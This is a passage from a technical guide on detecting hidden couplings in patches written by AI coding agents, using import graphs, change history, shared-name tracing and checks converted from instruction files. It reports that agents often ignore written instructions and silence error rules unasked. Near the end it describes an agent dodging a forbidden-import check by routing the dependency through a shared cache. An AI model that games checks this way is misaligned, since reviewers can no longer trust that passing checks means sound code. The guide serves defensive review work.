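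No one seems to have published a count of how often agents silence error-handling rules without being asked, so a team should watch for this in its own patches. A script can list every suppression comment a patch adds and every rule it turns off in a configuration file, and require a person to approve each one. Someone other than the developer who requested the patch should give the approval, because that developer mainly wants the issue closed.

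Such a check is needed even when the agent has been given instructions, because it may ignore them. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 agent pull requests from 81 projects. Only 4.7% came with explicit instructions about logging, and agents ignored those instructions 67% of the time. The study recommends enforcing logging rules with automatic checks before a merge. These figures cover only logging, and agents may follow rules about exceptions more closely.

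## Checks for new dependencies

Comparing escape sets can't catch every bad version of the example patch. Suppose the agent had caught only `Timeout` and then returned a rate from billing's table. `get_rate` could still raise `RateUnavailable` and `ValueError`, as in the sound fix, so the comparison would give the same result for both. But the agent's version would depend on billing. A check can look for such a dependency in the import graph, the project's history, or the names that two modules share.

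### Comparing the import graph before and after

A program can read each file's imports before and after a patch and subtract one list from the other. The full check works as follows:

1. Parse every source file in the old version and list its imports.
2. Match each import to a module in the project, and set aside outside libraries.
3. Do the same for the new version.
4. List the arrows that exist only in the new graph.
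5. Report each new arrow that breaks a rule about which module may import which.
6. For each new arrow from A to B, search for a route from B back to A. If there is one, the arrow closes a cycle.

A short Python function can list the imports in one file:

```python
import ast

def imports(source):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
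            found |= {alias.name for alias in node.names}
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            found.add(node.module)
    return found
```

For the example patch, `imports(new) - imports(old)` gives `logging` and `billing.cache`. `logging` comes with Python, so the only new dependency between the project's modules is from `rates` to `billing.cache`. `ast.walk` also visits the code inside functions, so it would find the import that the earlier patch put inside `close_account`. A tool that recorded which modules loaded at startup would miss it.

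The cycle search should run on whole packages, where the example patch closes a cycle, and again on individual files, to find cycles inside a package. A rule that `rates` may not import billing catches the patch at either level.

The earlier patch that read `ledger._entries` added no arrow to the import graph. A more detailed graph, with an arrow for each function or variable that one module uses from another, would gain an arrow to `_entries`. A rule could then reject arrows to names that start with an underscore. Such uses are easy to detect when the module's name comes directly before the variable's, as it does here. If the report had received the ledger as an object from another function, the tool would first have to work out the object's type, which is difficult in Python.

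### Rules that a team writes in advance

Several free tools check imports against a team's own rules, and they usually run along with the tests. The exchange rate program could use three rules: `rates` may not import billing, web pages may not import database code, and packages may not form cycles. By default, import-linter also applies a ban to indirect imports, so it would report a violation if `rates` imported a helper that imports billing.

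| Tool | Language | Dependencies inside functions | Existing violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchUnit | Java | Counted, because it reads compiled classes and sees what each method uses | Can store them and report only new ones |
| import-linter | Python | Counted like imports at the top of a file | A list of imports to ignore |
| dependency-cruiser | JavaScript, TypeScript | Counted if the code writes out the module's name | A file of known violations |

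None of the three can follow a dependency whose target isn't known until run time, as in `importlib.import_module(name)`. Checkers also miss more ordinary dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten tools reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code.

The timing of the check also matters. In one industrial study, more than half of the violations a tool had found were still there four months later, and the architects often changed the model instead of the code. In another project, the check ran automatically as part of the build, and developers fixed the violations before each release. Checking each patch also means that the person who requested the dependency is still available to explain it.

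### Reflexion models

These tools compare the structure a team intended with the one it has. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) introduced an early form of this comparison in *Software Reflexion Models*. They observed that engineers often think about a program as boxes and arrows on a whiteboard, and that such drawings are "almost always inaccurate". Their method needs three inputs:

- the engineer's drawing
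- a list of dependencies that a tool extracts from the code, such as which function calls which
- a mapping that assigns files or functions to the boxes

The mapping turns the extracted dependencies into arrows between boxes. If H is the set of arrows in the drawing and S is the set from the code, the comparison gives:

convergences = H ∩ S

divergences = S − H

absences = H − S

Convergences are arrows that appear in both the code and the drawing (∩ keeps what two sets have in common). Divergences appear only in the code, and absences only in the drawing. Suppose the drawing for the exchange rate program has arrows from the report to `rates`, from billing to `rates`, and from `rates` to the feed client, and the original code matches it. The example patch adds an arrow from `rates` to billing, which is a divergence.

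The earlier patch to the account page adds a divergence, the arrow from the web pages to the database. If no other page uses billing, the arrow from the web pages to billing also becomes an absence, which suggests that the patch bypassed a layer rather than just adding a shortcut.

The method works on large programs. A developer used it to study memory management in NetBSD, an operating system with about 250,000 lines of C. The mapping took seven lines, one of which assigned every file with "pager" in its name to a single box, and the tool produced the result in 20 seconds. One divergence led from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. The developer read the calls behind it and learned that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager. Murphy and colleagues also found a few layer violations in a program restructuring tool.

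As with lint rules, a team can compute the model before and after a patch and look only at the divergences and absences the patch adds.

### Files that usually change together

Some couplings that the import graph misses show up in the project's history, as files that developers keep changing together. Two numbers describe the pattern. Support is the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) that changed both A and B. Confidence is the share of commits changing A that also changed B:

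confidence(A → B) = support(A, B) / number of commits that changed A

Suppose 40 commits have changed `rates.py`, and 30 of those also changed `billing/invoices.py`. The support is 30 and the confidence is 30/40, or 0.75. When a patch changes only `rates.py`, it is therefore worth asking whether `billing/invoices.py` needs a change too. If 120 commits have changed `billing/invoices.py`, the confidence in the other direction is only 30/120, or 0.25, so a patch that changes only that file is not unusual.

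For the example patch, this question would lead a reviewer to the handler that can no longer run. But the sound fix also changes only `rates.py`, so it would prompt the same question even though billing needs no change. The method can suggest which file to read, but it can't show whether the patch is sound.

*Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005) describes and tests ROSE, a tool built around these two numbers. The paper found that tracking functions and variables as well as files helps. In Eclipse, a programming environment, developers had changed one settings file 40 times, and 20 of those commits also changed a certain properties file, giving a confidence of 0.5. A single array in the settings file had changed 11 times, and the properties file had changed with it 10 times, giving a confidence of 0.91. ROSE also linked a C function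 to a Python function and connected code to its documentation, which an import graph for one language can't do.

To measure ROSE's accuracy, the researchers took commits from eight open-source projects and tried to predict parts of each commit from the project's earlier history.

| What ROSE received | Thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One item from a commit | Support 1, confidence 0.1 | Suggested others in 66% of cases. When it did, one of its top three suggestions was right 70% of the time |
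| A commit with one item removed | Support 3, confidence 0.9 | Gave a warning in 3% of cases. About two thirds of the items it then named were right |
| A complete commit | Support 3, confidence 0.9 | Gave a false alarm in 2% of cases |

The thresholds for warnings were strict to limit false alarms. With a confidence of 0.75, the example patch would not have triggered one.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that developers should take the warnings seriously because false alarms were rare. But most commits are probably complete, so even a 2% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. If 100 of 1,000 commits lacked a necessary change, ROSE would warn about 3 of them and about 18 of the 900 complete ones. This estimate is rough because the two tests weighted commits differently, but the results seem better suited to a short reading list for the reviewer than to blocking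 a merge.

In the 2004 conference version of the paper, which averages its results differently, Zimmermann and colleagues compared whole files with smaller items. Using files raised the share of missing changes that ROSE found from 4% to 7% and the false alarms from 2.0% to 2.7%. Maffort and others, in later work that Ghimire and Damian cite, used version history to find likely violations of the intended architecture. In three systems, between 54% and 63% of their warnings were correct.

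This method works less well on new code, because a new function has no history. ROSE partly compensates by learning what usually changes when someone adds anything to a given file. When it made suggestions, they covered an average of 44% of the remaining changes in commits that only edited existing code, but 25% in commits that added or deleted something. Eclipse's history became useful within a month, but its developers made about 56 commits a day. A program that an agent wrote last week has almost no history to learn from.

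Large commits are a problem too. A commit that changes 40 files contains 780 pairs of files, and most of those pairs are unrelated. ROSE ignored every commit that changed more than 30 items, mainly to exclude merges of long-running work. If agents often submit patches of that size, the same limit would discard much of a project's recent history. Links between files can also be missed when an agent changes two related files in separate pull requests, because no commit then contains both. Grouping changes by issue instead of by commit would help.

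Past mistakes also affect the statistics. If agents made ten more commits that changed `rates.py` but wrongly failed to update billing, the confidence would fall from 0.75 to 30/50, or 0.60, and the tool would be less likely to flag the next such omission. A team can also rerun the analysis a few months after merging an agent's patches. If two files have started to change together since then, one of those patches may have coupled them.

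### Tracing shared names and data

A shared cache key or file connects two modules as soon as a patch is written, so there is no need to wait for a history. To find such connections, a tool can take these steps:

1. Collect the names in the patch that other code could share: settings, environment variables, cache keys, file paths, database tables and columns, and variables that belong to a module.
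2. Search the whole project for each name, including database scripts, deployment files and job schedules.
3. Separate the places that write the value from those that read it.
4. Report any name that the patch starts to read or write and that another module also uses.

If the invoice file fills billing's table, the result for the example patch could look like this:

```text
billing.cache.LAST_RATES
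    created   billing/cache.py        empty
    written   billing/invoices.py
    read      rates.py                new in this patch
```

The import graph shows only that `rates` uses something from billing. The trace also shows that the table starts out empty and which file fills it.

A text search for the earlier cache key `billing:last_run` would miss code that builds the key from parts, though a search for the fixed part, `:last_run`, would still find it. Another option is to record the names while the tests run. If all cache access goes through one function, that function can log each key and the module that used it. But this record covers only the code that the tests run. If the example patch had read its fallback rate from the cache, only a test that made the feed fail would have recorded the key.

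Names such as `status` and `id` occur all over most projects, so a tool that reported every match would be useless. A checker can list rare names first, because a key that appears in exactly two modules is much more likely to be a real connection than a common one.

Copied rules are harder to trace because the two copies may not share a name. Clone detectors look for repeated code. A typical one breaks code into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and reports long sequences that occur more than once. Some also replace variable names with a placeholder so that renaming doesn't hide a copy. They need a minimum length, often dozens of tokens, because short sequences repeat by chance. They would miss the copy in the earlier search page, which repeated billing's rule about six-digit invoice numbers in a single line. Searching for the prefix `INV-` would find billing's version if it contains that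 prefix. If billing only checks that the number has six digits, neither method would connect the two copies.

Modules can also share data without introducing a new name, as in the earlier patch to `currencies.py`. A simple pattern rule could report functions that directly return a module-level list or dictionary, though many of these functions would be harmless.

### Turning written instructions into checks

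Many teams already write dependency rules in the instruction files that their agents read. ContextCov, Sharma's tool, turns those sentences into checks. It keeps track of the headings above each instruction, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites the instruction as a complete rule and assigns it to one of four kinds:

| Kind of rule | How ContextCov checks it | Checks in the trial |
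|---|---|---|
| Commands that the agent may run | Intercepts the command | 296 |
| Patterns in the code | Searches the syntax tree | 241 |
| Structure that a program can verify, such as layers and cycles | Builds and searches the import graph | 158 |
| Structure that needs judgment | Asks a language model, which can only warn | 93 |

For the first three kinds, another model writes a short Python program that the team can read and edit before using. A rule that `rates` must not import billing would become a search of the import graph. The last kind gets the least reliable check, even though it covers the coupling that is hardest to see. VS Code's rule against using another component's storage keys belongs here, because the import graph doesn't show who owns a key.

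Sharma had an agent based on GPT-5.2 attempt 300 tasks from 12 Python projects in three ways. In one, the agent had only the instructions. In the other two, it also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from a second language model or from ContextCov.

| Feedback | Patches with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

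The first column of results favours ContextCov, because the tool's own checks produced the scores and only its agent had seen the checks' messages. The share of tasks solved is a fairer measure, since it comes from the benchmark's tests. It shows that the checks didn't stop the agent from fixing bugs, and the improvement over both alternatives was statistically significant, though Sharma didn't correct for multiple comparisons. After ContextCov's feedback, the only remaining violations concerned patterns in the code. The paper doesn't report how many structural violations there were before the feedback, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the tool prevents bad dependencies.

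The checks also reported 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. People examined a sample of 384 and judged 82.8% of them real and the rest false alarms. The projects had no instruction files, so a language model had written them from the documentation and settings. Rules that developers write by hand may be vaguer. ContextCov deliberately interprets unclear instructions strictly, so it turns "Use pnpm", which names one package manager, into a ban on three others throughout the project. It could likewise turn a loose sentence such as "keep rates and billing separate" into a ban on billing's legitimate import of `rates`.

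An agent that gets an error message about a forbidden import may also remove the import and keep the dependency. In the example patch, it could have billing store its rates in a shared cache and then write:

```diff
-        return billing.cache.LAST_RATES.get(currency, 1.0)
+        return cache.get("last_rates", {}).get(currency, 1.0)
```

The import check now passes, but `get_rate` still returns 1.0 until billing has run, and the connection is harder to find than before. Sharma doesn't report whether agents did this, but the possibility is a good reason to run the import rules and the search for shared names together.

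### Whether the written rules match the code

A check that enforces a wrong rule pushes the program towards the wrong structure. Ghimire and Damian examined how well instruction files matched the code in 3,346 open-source projects. The instruction files were mostly accurate about the locations of files and folders. The researchers estimated that 2.2% of 41,090 such references were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. When a file or folder disappeared, developers corrected or removed 61% of the references to it, usually in the same commit.

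The dependency rules were less reliable. Code already broke 33 of the 184 rules when developers wrote them. In 26 of those cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One rule banned a standard data library from "business code" that already imported it 107 times. Another banned a library of interface components because the team was removing it, and imports of it fell from 132 to 74.

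Such a rule describes a goal, and enforcing it on the whole program would make every patch fail. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating in the file which rules are goals and what the current exceptions are. A check that compares the old and new versions can then allow the 74 remaining imports and reject any new ones. If the people who know the code think an old import is right, they should correct the rule.

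Converting sentences into checks also caused errors. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to turn each sentence into a list of folders and forbidden imports, and an ordinary program then searched the code. It reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but people confirmed only 33 of them. In 15 of the other 18, the converted rule didn't match the sentence or left out an exception the developers had stated. The search also missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that had seemed intact. About half of the sentences that stated a dependency rule couldn't be checked, for example because they named a part of the program that didn't correspond to any folder.

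The results for individual commits are the closest available estimate of how a check on patches would perform. The program flagged 30 of 7,480 commits as adding a forbidden import, and people confirmed 14 of them. They found no violations in 100 of the unflagged commits. More than half of the alarms were false, but 30 is few enough for a person to read every one. Before a team lets a rule block merges, someone should run it on the current code and read the results, which would expose most of the badly converted rules.

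### Which couplings each check finds

The table applies the three methods to the example patch and to the patches described earlier. "Possible" in the history column means that the tool would flag the patch if the affected files had often changed together before. The changes in the last three rows need other checks. Comparing escape sets finds the changed exception, and running the old and new functions on the same input finds the default discount. To find the change in the schedule, someone has to know that one job needs the other's results.

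| Patch | Import graphs compared | Change history | Shared names traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_rate` reads billing's table | Found | Possible | Found |
| Account page bypasses billing | Found | Missed | Found, through the name of the database table |
| Import inside `close_account` closes a cycle | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Report reads `ledger._entries` | Found only if the graph includes variables | Missed | Found |
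| Report reads billing's cache key | Missed | Missed | Found, unless billing builds the key from parts |
| Statistics job reads billing's file | Missed | Missed | Found, but not the order of the jobs |
| Search page copies the invoice number rule | Missed | Missed | Found only if both copies contain `INV-` |
| New order status shifts the stored numbers | Missed | Possible | Partly, by listing the code that uses the column |
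| `currencies.py` returns its own list | Missed | Missed | Missed without a special pattern rule |
| `upload` raises a different exception | Missed | Possible | Missed |
| Missing discount becomes 0 | Missed | Possible | Missed |
| Billing moves to a later hour than the statistics job | Missed | Missed | Missed |
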